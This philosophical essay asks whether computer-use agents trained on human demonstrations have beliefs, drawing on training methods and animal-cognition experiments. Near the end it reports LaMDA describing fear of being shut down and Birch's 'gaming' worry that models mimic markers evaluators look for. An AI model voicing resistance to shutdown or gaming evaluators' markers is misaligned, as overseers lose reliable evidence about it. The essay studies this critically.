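# Can the actions of AI agents trained on human behavior show that they have beliefs?

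## What belief is taken to be, and how language-model agents are trained

A belief is a state that represents the world as being some way and that guides action together with the believer's goals. Someone who wants coffee and believes that the tin is in the cupboard opens the cupboard. Animals cannot report their beliefs, so researchers attribute beliefs to them partly on the basis of their behavior. The same question now arises for language-model agents, which are language models that take actions in an environment, such as running commands or clicking on a screen, and receive the results. Agents look for things, respond to changes and complete long tasks, much as someone with beliefs about the task would. But developers train them largely on records of what people say and do, and people have beliefs. The philosophers Jonathan Birch and Kristin Andrews described a similar difficulty in the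 debate about sentience (the capacity to feel) and named it the gaming problem. A system that has learned from human behavior may show the signs of a mental state whether or not it has the state, and without any intent to deceive. Whether this problem also undermines evidence of belief depends partly on what belief is and partly on how agents come to act as they do.

### The moved file

Suppose a user asks an agent to add October's figures to a spreadsheet in a folder named "reports". The agent lists the folder's contents, and the spreadsheet is not there. It searches the disk, and the search prints the spreadsheet's new path, in a folder named "archive". The agent opens the spreadsheet there and adds the figures.

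The natural explanation of these commands is that the agent now believes the spreadsheet is in "archive", but we could explain them while assuming much less. Records of people working at a command line contain many episodes in which someone can't find a file, runs a search, and uses the path it printed in the next command. An agent could have learned this pattern (roughly, "after a search, reuse the path") without having any state that both represents where the spreadsheet is and affects what the agent does in other situations.

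Both explanations fit the command the agent has just run, but they lead to different predictions about what it would do next. If the user asks it to delete "archive" to free up space, an agent that believes the spreadsheet is in that folder, and has reason to keep it, will move it out first or ask, whereas an agent with only the habit of reusing paths will delete the folder. An agent without the belief might still move the spreadsheet or ask if it has a second habit that covers this case.

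### Belief as a pattern in what an agent does

Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to be disposed to behave in certain ways across many actual and possible situations. In a well-known version from 1984, the philosopher Robert Stalnaker says that to believe that P is to be disposed to do what would satisfy one's desires if P and one's other beliefs were true. To desire that P is to be disposed to do what would bring P about if one's beliefs were true. Each definition depends on the other, so an action shows a belief only relative to a goal. If an agent's goal is to edit a spreadsheet, opening it in "archive" fits the belief that it is there. If the goal were to open every file on the disk, the same command would show nothing about where the agent believed the spreadsheet was.

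Interpretationists, among them Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, hold that a system has beliefs if attributing beliefs and goals to it makes good sense of its behavior. To exclude thermometers, Dennett requires that the attribution explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artifact would.

On both views, going to the new location with one command is only a small part of believing that the file is there. The agent must also be disposed to stop looking in "reports", to give the new path when someone asks for it, to take care with "archive", and to go back to "reports" if it learns that someone has returned the file. If it has all these dispositions, it has the belief, whatever is going on inside it. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) conclude that language agents have beliefs on all viable accounts of this kind that do not make conscious experience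 part of belief, and that on many of them simpler systems do too. Their main example is a simulated town whose inhabitants Park and colleagues built in 2023 using the model GPT-3.5. One inhabitant, whose description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, met every resident, invited them and asked what activities they would like. Little besides that goal connects these conversations.

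Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, are less sure. They grant that it is natural to describe a coding agent as having beliefs about the current code. But the user's prompt sets the agent's goals, each session starts fresh, and what looks like one set of goals may be a mix of goals left by training and the current instructions. They think instability may be the most serious threat, because slightly rewording a request can change what a model does. An agent that protects "archive" under one wording and deletes it under another has only part of the pattern. They consider the reply that each session produces a separate agent with its own beliefs. This works fairly well for the moved file, since a belief about where a file is need not outlast the task, but it doesn't help with an agent that wavers within a single session.

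Some dispositionalists hold that belief involves more than dispositions to behave. Eric Schwitzgebel also includes dispositions to have conscious experiences, so an agent that behaved as a believer would but had no experiences would be a borderline case of belief.

### Belief as an inner state

Representationalists, probably the majority of philosophers of mind, hold that believing that P means having an inner state with P as its content and the right causal role. In 1987, Jerry Fodor set out conditions for such states that many later discussions use. The states must be capable of being true or false, have causal powers, and largely fit the generalizations of everyday psychology, such as that people do what they believe will get them what they want.

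Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini look for such a state in the agent's text. The inhabitants of the simulated town keep their memories as English sentences in a file, and a program feeds the relevant sentences back to the model when it plans. In the moved-file case, the equivalent is the printed search result or a note the agent writes to itself. On its own, such text is a weak candidate, because a ten-line script that reads a path from a log and opens whatever is there also contains a string that can be true or false and that causes what the script does. But the script has nothing like everyday psychology, because it doesn't combine the path with other information. Fodor's last condition is therefore mainly what separates beliefs from strings like this one, and it is also the hardest condition to check by reading text.

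Goldstein and Levinstein look instead to activations, the patterns of activity in the network as it processes an input. They ask whether activations carry information about the world, whether the model's output depends on them, whether the model reasons with them in familiar ways, and whether relations among them mirror relations among the things they represent. In the example of the moved file, some pattern would have to differ depending on where the spreadsheet is, altering that pattern would have to change which path the agent opens, and the same pattern would have to affect how the agent responds to the request to delete "archive". Researchers have found states that meet the first two conditions in a small model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A classifier could identify the contents of each square from the activations with an error rate of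 1.7%, and editing the activations changed which moves the model predicted.

On a representational account, the fact that the agent went to "archive" does not settle whether it has the belief. If it does, the belief helped cause the action, but a state that falls short of belief could have had the same effect. Psychofunctionalism, a stricter view, holds that the science of human cognition should specify the causal role of belief. Its adherents may deny that a system has beliefs if it is built as differently from a human as a language model is.

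### Accounts on which a state's history matters

Other theories hold that a state's content depends partly on its history. According to teleosemantic theories, such as Ruth Millikan's (1984), what a state represents depends on the function of the system that produces it, and that function depends on what the system was selected for. In Karen Neander's example, toads have perceptual states that respond to small, dark, moving objects. Toads with those states caught more flies, so on this account the states represent small, dark, moving objects. Fred Dretske appealed to learning within an individual's lifetime. He held that a state represents whatever it carried information about at the end of the period in which the subject acquired it.

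Two agents could then run the same commands, with much the same internal activity, but differ in what that activity is about because training favored it for different reasons. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is selection in the relevant sense, because network settings that reduce error persist, just as traits that help an organism survive do. Training adjusts the settings toward lower error, while mutation is random, but they see no reason for the difference to matter, since training and natural selection both provide a standard for what counts as working properly or badly.

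That leaves open what training selected for. A pattern of activity may have persisted because it helped the model predict what a person would type next, or because it helped an agent find files. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that representing the world can be a means to predicting text, in which case selection for prediction is also selection for representation. This is plausible where a model can't predict the text without keeping track of the facts, but less clearly right for the moved file, where the path to predict is already on the screen.

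### Markers

Whichever account is correct, an observer usually has to start from behavior. A marker is an observable behavior that raises the probability of a mental state without proving it. Going to the new location, "archive", is a candidate marker for the belief that the file has moved. It is a marker only if agents with that belief are more likely to go there than agents without it.

A dispositionalist treats a marker of belief as a sample of the pattern that belief consists in, as a hot day is a sample of a hot climate, while a representationalist treats it as closer to a symptom of an underlying state. Both need to know what else could have produced the behavior in this particular agent, which depends on how developers made it.

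### Copying text

Training starts with pretraining, in which developers give a neural network the opening of an existing text and the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). They then adjust the network to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeat this over an enormous quantity of text. This is copying in a plain sense, since the target is always what the text's author wrote. People wrote much of the text, and some of it, such as manuals and forum threads, is about using computers. A model may therefore have been trained on many descriptions of missing files before anyone asks it to find one.

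Some developers add a round of the same training on material about computer use. ByteDance's *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes training its model on internet tutorials, recorded demonstrations, and the company's own recordings of annotators thinking aloud as they worked. Experts demonstrated complex tasks, while novices worked through unfamiliar ones by trial and error and by searching the web. Software transcribed the speech, a language model cleaned up the transcripts, and the company matched them to the actions on screen. An agent trained on such data copies both what people do and a cleaned-up version of what they say they are thinking.

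### Copying actions

The next stage uses trajectories. A trajectory is a recorded sequence of observations and actions from one attempt at a task. In imitation learning, an agent is trained to reproduce the actions in trajectories, and the person or system that took those actions is called the demonstrator. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) says that many developers start with demonstrations by people or scripts and then train with rewards.

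Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *OpenCUA*, document the human side of this in detail. They built a tool that runs in the background on annotators' own computers and records the screen, the mouse and the keyboard. The dataset they describe, AgentNet, holds 22,625 tasks by human annotators: about 12,000 on Windows and 5,000 each on macOS and Ubuntu. A task takes 18.6 steps on average, which comes to roughly 420,000 recorded steps. (They trained two of their models on a larger pool of 41,428 trajectories.)

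Raw recordings are too dense to train on, since a single task can produce thousands of mouse movements and key presses. The team therefore merged them into larger actions such as "click here" or "type this text", and paired each action with a screenshot from just before it. For clicks they went back to a frame from before the mouse began to move, because a pointer already resting on the button would give the answer away. The result is a series of pairs of state and action, $(s_0, a_0), (s_1, a_1), \ldots$, under an instruction $I$. Training raises the probability that the model gives to the demonstrator's action given everything up to that point:

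$$P(a_i \mid I, s_0, a_0, \ldots, s_i)$$

In a recording of the moved file, one pair would be a screenshot of the search results and a double-click on the new location. The agent does well on that pair if it gives the double-click a high probability. The formula does not measure whether the figures end up in the right spreadsheet.

Wang and colleagues had a Claude model write the reasoning for each of these actions after the annotators had taken it. They added this reasoning to the training data because an agent trained on the pairs alone completed only 4.4% of the tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday desktop work. A checking component also marked wrong or redundant steps so that training would skip them. With these and other changes, their largest model reached 45.0% on a revised version of the benchmark.

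Companies have sought such recordings from their own staff. In April 2026 Meta announced that it would log employees' keystrokes and mouse clicks to train its models, which it said "need real examples of how people actually use" computers (Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*). By September Meta had suspended the program after protests and an internal leak of the collected data (Business Standard, 2026, *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired*).

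The demonstrator can also be another model. Gupta, Wolters and colleagues (2026), in *MolmoWeb*, trained web agents on 36,000 human trajectories, about 623,000 steps, and on about 105,000 trajectories from agents running on Google's Gemini models. They used no reinforcement learning. Gemini learned from human text, so an agent that copies it picks up human habits indirectly. The dataset also includes 16,000 trajectories in which a fixed program followed links from page to page. A language model had picked those links and afterwards wrote an instruction that the route would satisfy.

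Training has shifted toward demonstrations by models because they can produce more capable agents. Gupta and colleagues collected 2,700 trajectories from people and 2,700 from Gemini agents for the same instructions. On one web benchmark, the agent trained on Gemini's trajectories completed 53.0% of tasks, while the agent trained on human trajectories completed 35.4%. They suspect that human trajectories are harder to imitate because people explore and take detours. The *ProCUA-SFT Technical Report* (2026) reports that further training on AgentNet's human demonstrations cut an existing agent's success rate on OSWorld from 26.3% to between 8% and 10%, whereas training on data from 93,000 synthetic trajectories raised it to 45.0%.

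### Training for task success

In task-success training, a form of reinforcement learning, developers reward the agent when its actions complete the task. *UI-Mate* (2026), which describes another computer-use agent, states that the aim is task completion "rather than action imitation".

The Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen team and its partners explain one way of doing this. Bai, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-CUA*, first trained their agent on demonstrations by people and by teacher models. They then built about 40,000 tasks, each with a starting state and a program that inspects the computer at the end and returns a score between 0 and 1. The agent makes a group of attempts at a task, and each attempt $i$ gets an advantage

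$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r + \delta}$$

where $r_i$ is its score, $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores, and $\delta$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes the reasoning and actions in attempts with a positive advantage more probable, and those in attempts with a negative advantage less probable.

Suppose the agent tries the moved-file task eight times, and the figures end up in the right spreadsheet three times. If a success scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48. Each success then gets an advantage of about +1.29 and each failure about −0.77. An attempt that searched the disk and one that immediately guessed "archive" receive the same advantage if both succeed. The calculation does not compare the agent's actions with a demonstrator's.

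The attempts come from a model trained by copying, and reward can strengthen only what that model sometimes tries. The team chose tasks accordingly, running each candidate eight times and keeping it only if at least one attempt succeeded and at least one failed. In the last round, the score on held-out tasks rose from 0.734 before reinforcement learning to 0.770 at its best. Most of the competence was in place before that round's reinforcement learning began, although earlier rounds had shaped the demonstrations that this one started from.

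Human patterns can also enter through the reward. For open-ended web tasks that no program can check, ByteDance had UI-TARS-2 itself score the attempts, using the text of each attempt and its last five screenshots. A model that learned from people therefore determines what counts as success in those tasks.

Developers often repeat the stages, which blurs the line between copying and reward. In the *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report*, the model produced by reinforcement learning generates new trajectories, and the good ones join the demonstrations for the next round, so the agent copies its own earlier successes. ByteDance also had annotators watch the agent work and, at each step, accept an action it proposed or substitute a better one, so the resulting trajectories are partly a person's and partly the agent's. In *CUA-Master* (2026), developers similarly add newly verified trajectories to the old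 ones, restart imitation from the same base model each time, and finish by training with rewards based on the results of execution. After a few such rounds, an agent may open the spreadsheet in "archive" because people did so in the recordings it was trained on, because another model did, or because its own earlier attempts at similar tasks succeeded.

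## Why an animal's actions can be evidence of belief

A rat that presses a lever for food may want food and believe that pressing brings it. Or it may have only a habit, like an agent that reuses whatever path a search has output. In that case, earlier rewards have strengthened a link between seeing the lever and pressing it. Animal psychologists look for experiments in which a rat with this desire and belief would behave differently from a rat with only the habit. In a 1990 paper, Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson set out criteria for judging what such experiments show.

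### The belief and desire criteria

Heyes and Dickinson proposed that an animal's action should be explained by beliefs and desires only if experiments show that it depends on both. An action meets their belief criterion if it depends on a belief that the action causes access to an outcome, for example that pressing a lever causes access to a food pellet. It meets their desire criterion if it depends on the animal wanting that outcome at the time. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* gives almost the same two conditions for what psychologists call goal-directed action.

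Experimenters can test for the belief by changing what the action causes. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes the standard procedure. A rat first learns to press a lever for food. The experimenters then deliver the same food whether or not it presses. Rats press less after this, as we would expect if they had been pressing because they believed it got them more food.

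Some behavior that looks purposeful is not good evidence of belief. Wayne Hershberger put chicks in front of a food bowl that retreated as they approached and came closer as they backed away, and the chicks kept running at it. Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff objected that getting food about 30% of the time might be enough to sustain a belief that approaching works. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, replied by citing the behavior of a single pigeon. The bird had learned that a small visual signal meant food, and it pecked at the signal. The experimenters then withheld the food on every trial in which it pecked. The pecking died away, food began to follow the signal again, and the pecking came back. The pigeon went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. Each time, the pecking was revived by food that arrived when the bird had not pecked, which a belief that pecking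 brings food can't explain.

### Rats that no longer want the food

Outcome devaluation tests the desire criterion. Experimenters make the result of an action unattractive and see whether the animal acts differently before it has had a chance to relearn the action. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind whether or not they pressed. They then paired the earned food with illness for some rats and the free food with illness for others, so that each rat came to dislike one of the two. When the rats could press the lever again, this time without receiving any food, those that had come to dislike the earned food pressed less than those that had come to dislike the free food.

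Both groups had been ill and had come to avoid one of the foods, so neither sickness nor a general loss of appetite explains the difference. Pressing the lever had never made a rat ill either. The rats had learned at different times that pressing the lever brings a certain food and that this food was bad, and they combined the two facts in the test.

A habit would not produce this result. When a rat forms a habit, the reward strengthens the link between the lever and pressing, but the rat stores nothing about what the reward was. Making the food disgusting doesn't weaken that link, so the rat will keep pressing until pressing itself has a bad result. The lever must therefore deliver nothing during the test, because the disgusting food would punish each press and even a rat with only a habit would soon stop.

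In 1996, Dickinson and others addressed the possibility that the rats recoiled from the lever because it had become a signal for the food, without representing what pressing does. They gave rats a single rod to push one way for one food and the other way for another. After the experimenters devalued one of the foods, the rats pushed less in the direction that had earned it. Recoiling from the rod would not explain this, because the rod was the same for both foods.

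A skeptic may prefer to call the rat's information about the lever an association between a movement and a food. In *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, Starzak and Newen take a belief to be information that can combine with other information and with different desires, and so affect many kinds of behavior. They think that states can have these features to different degrees. By that standard, the rat's information is at least somewhat like a belief, because its effect on behavior changes with what the rat wants.

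A rat can also fail the test even when it isn't acting out of habit. Suppose a hungry rat learns to earn pellets with one action and sugar water with another, and the experimenters then make it thirsty. It should now favor the action that earned sugar water. According to *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*, rats do this only if they have already had a chance to drink the sugar water while thirsty. Otherwise, they apparently haven't learned how good sugar water is when they are thirsty. Heyes and Dickinson cite this result to warn that an experimenter may have failed to change an animal's desire at all.

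### When practice turns an action into a habit

In 1982 Christopher Adams, Dickinson's co-author on the first study, compared rats that had earned 100 rewards by pressing with rats that had earned 500. Devaluation reduced pressing in the first group, but the rats with more practice pressed as much as before. Rats may keep pressing because the procedure failed to put them off the food, and *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure* reports a useful check on this. Its rats also kept pressing after devaluation, but they made fewer visits to the place where the food arrives than rats whose food was still good, so they had gone off the food even though their pressing didn't reflect it.

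The amount of training it takes for rats to lose their sensitivity to devaluation varies widely. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, 13 rats were sensitive after one session of a particular kind of training, but rats trained that way soon stopped being sensitive. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that pressed for alcohol were still sensitive after at least 100 sessions. *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* found that even overtrained rats could adjust to being less hungry once they had eaten enough of the pellets in that state. Attempts to produce habits in people by overtraining have mostly failed, including those in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*.

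So we need the devaluation test to tell whether an animal is acting on a belief or out of habit. We can't tell from the amount of training or from the action itself, since a rat presses the lever in much the same way before and after pressing becomes a habit.

### Chimpanzees that don't know where the food is

Other experiments change what the animal knows but not what it wants. In *Chimpanzees consider alternative possibilities*, Engelmann, Völter and colleagues (2021) hid a piece of apple in one of two containers, each on its own platform out of reach. A rope ran through both platforms, with both ends in the chimpanzee's room. Pulling both ends together brought in both platforms. Pulling one end brought in only the platform on that side, and the other end slid out of the room. A chimpanzee should therefore pull both ends if it doesn't know where the apple is, but needs to pull only one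 if it does.

In the first experiment, six chimpanzees faced containers that were either see-through or covered. They pulled both ends more often when the containers were covered (p = 0.003), but chimpanzees may just be used to searching closed containers. In the second experiment, the containers were always covered, and nine chimpanzees were tested both with and without seeing the apple being hidden. They again pulled both ends more often when they hadn't seen it being hidden. This experiment was better controlled, but its result was weaker and only just met the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.044). The chimpanzees don't seem to have expected two pieces of apple, because they were less likely to open the second container if they had found food in the first.

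The results of a follow-up, *Chimpanzees prepare for alternative possible outcomes* (Engelmann, Völter and colleagues, 2023), are harder to interpret. An experimenter placed food on each of two tilting platforms and dropped a stone through a tube above them. A chimpanzee could save the food by holding a platform steady. A tube with one exit put only one platform at risk, while a forked tube could drop the stone on either. The 15 chimpanzees held both platforms on 73% of trials with the forked tube and on 49% with the single tube. *Can chimpanzees conceive of mutually exclusive future possibilities?* (Redshaw and Suddendorf, 2024) pointed out that holding both platforms makes no sense with a single tube, so chimpanzees evidently also do it for reasons other than preparing for two possible outcomes. The second exit may have drawn their attention to the second piece of food, and they may have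 wanted both pieces without considering where the stone might go. *Invited Reply* (Engelmann, Völter and colleagues, 2024) agreed that the extra exit was a possible confound and noted that chimpanzees had passed some tests of this kind and failed others.

*Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong* (Jones and Call, 2024) also gives a simpler explanation of the rope experiment. Pulling both ends might just be a way to keep both containers available, and the chimpanzee need not think about where the apple could be until it looks. Most of this dispute is about whether chimpanzees represent two possibilities as excluding each other. Redshaw and Suddendorf themselves think that animals may represent alternatives without representing that relation. A belief about where the apple is requires less. The second rope experiment is directly relevant to such a belief, because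 the chimpanzees faced the same closed containers and acted differently depending on what they had seen.

### A parrot, four cups and inference by exclusion

If an animal knows that food is in one of two cups and sees that one is empty, it can work out that the food is in the other. Many species choose the correct cup. But *Grey parrots use inferential reasoning based on acoustic cues alone* notes that an animal might just be avoiding the empty cup. It might also treat each cup as a possible location and rule one out without becoming more confident that the food is in the other.

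A version with four cups can show whether an animal infers where a treat must be or merely avoids the empty cup. The experimenter hides one treat in the left-hand pair and one in the right-hand pair, then shows that one of the left-hand cups is empty. The other left-hand cup must contain a treat, while each right-hand cup has a 50% chance of containing one. An animal that only avoids the empty cup or rules it out will choose at random among the remaining three, and so pick the certain one about 33% of the time. Shilpa Mody and Susan Carey found that children aged two and a half chose it 36% of the time, no better than guessing.

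Pepperberg, Gray and colleagues (2018), in *Logical reasoning by a Grey parrot?*, gave this four-cup task to Griffin, a 20-year-old grey parrot. He passed and did better than five-year-old children. He also passed a three-cup version, in which one cup certainly holds a treat and a second treat is in one of the other two. He could have passed the four-cup task by following a simple rule of choosing the cup next to the empty one. To check for this, the team gave him a reason to break the rule by sometimes hiding a better treat on the uncertain side. In an article for the bird-food company Lafeber, Pepperberg says that Griffin gambled often enough to show that he wasn't following the rule, although he stopped for a few trials whenever he lost.

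Until recently he was the only parrot known to have passed the four-cup task. Pepperberg and Hartsfield tested more birds in *A test of inference by exclusion in grey parrots (Psittacus erithacus)* (2025), and Pepperberg later reported in an article for Lafeber that all three did at least as well as five-year-olds.

Pepperberg does not claim that Griffin fully understands "or" and "not". Griffin might have tracked how likely each cup was to hold a treat, without any sentence-like thought. *Contrasting two versions of the 4-cup 2-item disjunctive syllogism task* adds that the original task only reveals an empty cup, so it doesn't test whether the animal also realizes that finding a treat in one cup means the other cup in the pair is empty.

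Jones and Call tested both inferences in chimpanzees with two cups and one grape. A chimpanzee chose a cup, the experimenter revealed what was in the other one, and the chimpanzee could then keep its choice or take half a grape instead. In the final experiment, the rate of taking the half grape, averaged across nine chimpanzees, was about 13% when the other cup was empty and about 71% when it held the grape. The chimpanzees too may have been adjusting probabilities.

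Whether Griffin reasoned with "or" or with probabilities matters more on some views of belief than on others. *The Lower Bounds of Belief* (2026) counts the rope and parrot experiments as evidence of belief because they suggest logical inference, and hence inner representations structured like language. On that view, the difference matters. On Starzak and Newen's less demanding view, either kind of reasoning would be enough, since in both cases the animal updates information about a hidden treat and uses it to get what it wants. The rule about the neighboring cup would have been a more serious problem, because an animal could follow it without representing where the treat was.

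### Passing for the wrong reason

In the early 1900s a horse in Berlin named Hans answered arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, had taught him for years, and a committee of experts found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then found that Hans was usually right when the questioner knew the answer and almost always wrong when the questioner didn't. Hans also failed when he couldn't see the questioner. Pfungst worked out that people unknowingly leaned forward very slightly after asking, which started Hans tapping, and raised their heads slightly when he reached the right number, which stopped him. Hans may well have had beliefs about when to stop tapping, but not about arithmetic.

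Robert Epstein, Robert Lanza and B. F. Skinner produced a wrong pass on purpose in 1981. Gordon Gallup had shown in 1970 that chimpanzees used to mirrors would touch a mark on their own faces that they could see only in a mirror, and many researchers took this as a sign of self-awareness. Epstein and his colleagues taught pigeons to peck at blue dots on their own bodies and, separately, to use a mirror to find blue dots on the wall of the chamber. They then put a dot on each bird's breast and fitted a bib that hid the dot from direct view. With a mirror in front of them, the pigeons bent down and pecked toward the dot. Nobody had rewarded them for that exact performance, but it needed little more than the two skills they had learned. (A later attempt to repeat the result failed, and another succeeded.)

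Evolution, like a trainer, can give an animal behavior that looks guided by belief. When a predator approaches its nest, a piping plover drags a wing as if it were broken and lures the predator away. The bird seems to understand what it is doing, and it learns which people are harmless. But Starzak and Newen point out that once a plover has identified a predator near its nest, the display is its only response, so it can use its information about predators in only one way. More generally, Heyes and Dickinson argue that an animal with well-adapted behavior will look rational in its natural surroundings whether or not it has beliefs. Researchers therefore have to study situations where the usual connections between actions and results no longer hold.

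### How comparative psychologists responded

Pfungst's tests led to blind testing, in which the people near the animal don't know the right answer or can't signal it. In the tilting-platform study, the person dropping the stone looked upward to avoid reacting to what the chimpanzee was doing. Researchers also try to keep their hopes from influencing how they score the animal's behavior. In *Chimpanzees spontaneously prepare for mutually exclusive possibilities*, Warren, Pilgrim and colleagues (2026) dropped food into a tube with two exits and had someone who didn't know the study's purpose score a fifth of the trials again. The experimenter knew which exit the food would come out of because she had set it. This matters less here because a cue from her would have drawn a hand to one exit, and the study was testing whether chimpanzees would cover both. Eleven of the 21 chimpanzees covered both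 exits at least once when first tested alone, and one did so on all 18 trials.

Another precaution is to look at first trials, or to withhold rewards during the test, so that the animal can't learn the answer from the test itself. *Do Asian elephants plan for mutually-exclusive outcomes?* reports that four-year-old children cover both exits of a forked tube on the first trial and keep doing so, while two-year-olds rarely do at first, though some learn to with practice. In the tilting-platform study, the chimpanzees' first trials differed little between the two tubes. Redshaw and Suddendorf counted eight that held both platforms on their first trial with the forked tube and seven that did so with the single tube. But a gap of 24 percentage points among 15 chimpanzees is fewer than four animals, so one trial each could easily miss it. Engelmann and colleagues also found no sign that the animals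 improved during the test.

Researchers also change the situation to see whether the ability carries over. In an earlier version of Jones and Call's grape experiment, the half grape took the place of the cup that the experimenter had removed, so the chimpanzees might have been responding to activity at that spot. In the final experiment, Jones and Call placed the half grape elsewhere and had the experimenter pretend to take out a grape even when the cup was empty. The difference between conditions had not been statistically significant across the earlier experiment, but it was now clear.

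Daniel Povinelli argues that experiments on higher-order thinking in animals share a structural flaw that more experiments of the same type can't fix. He worries that a chimpanzee that reasons about what another animal sees must first notice where that animal's head is pointing, and that noticing this might be enough to explain the chimpanzee's success. This objection is weaker against evidence for simple beliefs. To explain the rats' behavior in the devaluation experiment, a skeptic has to accept that they have information about what the lever delivers, which is most of what Heyes and Dickinson's criterion for belief requires.

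### What protects the evidence

Unlike AI agents trained on human behavior, animals don't learn their behavior by copying believers, and this difference is the basis for Birch and Andrews's claim that animals do not game markers. It rules out one source of error, but rewards and natural selection can also produce behavior that seems to come from a mental state the animal doesn't have. Rewards did this in the pigeons with blue dots, and natural selection did it in plovers, which drag a wing as if it were broken.

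The controls provide most of the evidence, because they create situations in which an animal with the belief would act differently from one without it. To choose the right controls, though, researchers need to know the animal's history. We discount the pigeons' performance because Epstein and his colleagues told us how they trained the birds. Someone who saw only the final test might have taken it as seriously as that of Gallup's chimpanzees. The devaluation experiment is convincing because the experimenters knew that pressing the lever had never made any of the rats sick.

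The absence of copying helps mainly by limiting the animal's relevant experience. A laboratory rat has had only a few weeks of such experience, nearly all of it arranged by the experimenters, so it is easy to find a situation the rat has never met. Even with animals, finding a new situation can be harder than this. The tilting-platform study and the tube study by Warren and colleagues both took place at the Ngamba Island sanctuary in Uganda, so some of the chimpanzees who "spontaneously" covered two exits may have seen a forked tube before.

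Animals that people have raised or trained intensively fall somewhere in between. The bonobo Kanzi first learned to communicate with printed symbols as an infant, while researchers were trying to teach them to his adoptive mother. He grew up among people who used symbols and speech, so he had many people with beliefs to learn from. In a 1993 study, Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and her colleagues gave him 660 spoken requests, and he carried out 72% correctly. His upbringing doesn't explain away this result, because many of the requests were odd combinations he was unlikely to have heard before, and on most trials the speaker was hidden behind a one-way mirror and couldn't signal to him.

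Such training can also change what an animal is able to do. Sarah Boysen's chimpanzees kept pointing at the larger of two piles of candy even though the pile they pointed at went to another chimpanzee. When Boysen replaced the candy with numerals, which the animals had learned from people, they chose the smaller number. Hurley's *Making sense of animals* uses animal experiments to argue that an animal's reasons for acting may be limited to a symbolic or social context. If so, what a human-trained chimpanzee does with numerals is evidence about that chimpanzee, and only indirectly about untrained chimpanzees.

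Griffin came to the laboratory at seven and a half weeks old and learned English words for objects, colors and shapes. His trainers know that he has no words for "or" or "not", so he can't have solved the four-cup task by repeating something people say about alternatives. If he had heard thousands of people talk through cup puzzles, his success would be weaker evidence, and Pepperberg would have needed a puzzle that none of them had discussed.

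## The argument that imitation spoils the evidence

Griffin's trainers knew which words he had learned. Nobody could list what a language model has learned, because developers train it on an enormous amount of text, and in much of that text people describe what they think and feel. In their 2023 Aeon essay *What Has Feelings?*, Andrews and Birch argued that a language model's behavior is therefore poor evidence of sentience. Birch developed the argument in a book and a later paper, and the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Jeremy Pober reached a similar conclusion by analyzing mimicry. They were all writing about sentience or consciousness, so parts of the argument have to change before it applies to belief.

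### LaMDA and the robotic patient

In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, leaked conversations with a language model named LaMDA. Its replies described a deep fear of being turned off, which "would be exactly like death for me". Lemoine believed that LaMDA was sentient. Google called the claim "wholly unfounded" and fired him for breaking its data security policies.

A person's description of their fear is evidence that they have feelings, but Andrews and Birch argue that the same words from LaMDA are not. Its training text contained plenty of information about which descriptions of feelings people find believable, and its designers wanted it to produce what a person might write in reply to the same prompt. We should therefore expect it to describe fear convincingly whether or not it feels any. Andrews and Birch call this gaming, and it doesn't require the system to intend anything.

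The same problem arises with facial expressions. Researchers at Imperial College London built a robotic patient that makes pained faces when someone presses on it, so that trainee doctors can learn how much force to use. Its software detects the pressure and produces an expression modeled on a typical human response. The designers weren't trying to convince anyone that the robot was in pain, but a visitor who knew nothing about the project might well be horrified. The robot's grimace shows only that someone has pressed hard, whereas a human patient's grimace is good evidence of pain.

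This is easy to see in the robot's case because its designers wrote the rule that links pressure to expressions. Nobody wrote the rules a language model uses to select its words. We know that its developers trained it to match human text, but much less about what it had to learn to do so. The comparison with the robot is a reason to doubt that a model's words show feelings, but it leaves open what else the model may have learned.

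### Greenwashing and the perfect score

Researchers looking for pain in animals check for several behaviors, since any one of them could occur without pain. They check whether the animal nurses its injuries, avoids places where it was hurt, and prefers places where it received a painkiller. They also check whether it gives up something it values to avoid a harmful stimulus, but does so only when the stimulus is severe enough (researchers have since posed trade-offs like this to language models). An octopus doesn't know what researchers are looking for, so if it shows many of these behaviors, Andrews and Birch think the best explanation is that it is sentient.

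A system with information about the list could show the same behaviors because people find them convincing. *Testing for Sentience in AI* (Birch, 2024), adapted from the book *The Edge of Sentience*, compares this to greenwashing, in which a company learns what people take as evidence of being eco-friendly and fakes it. Birch saw this while managing a small charity's finances. Some investment funds meant to exclude the companies with the biggest fossil fuel reserves, yet multinational oil and gas companies were among their top holdings. The companies had found ways to meet the funds' criteria without any commitment to moving away from fossil fuels. Adding more criteria would not help much if companies could study those too.

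Birch also suggests that a perfect score might be a bad sign. Any list of criteria is imperfect, so a truly green company would probably miss a few, whereas a company working from the list might meet them all.

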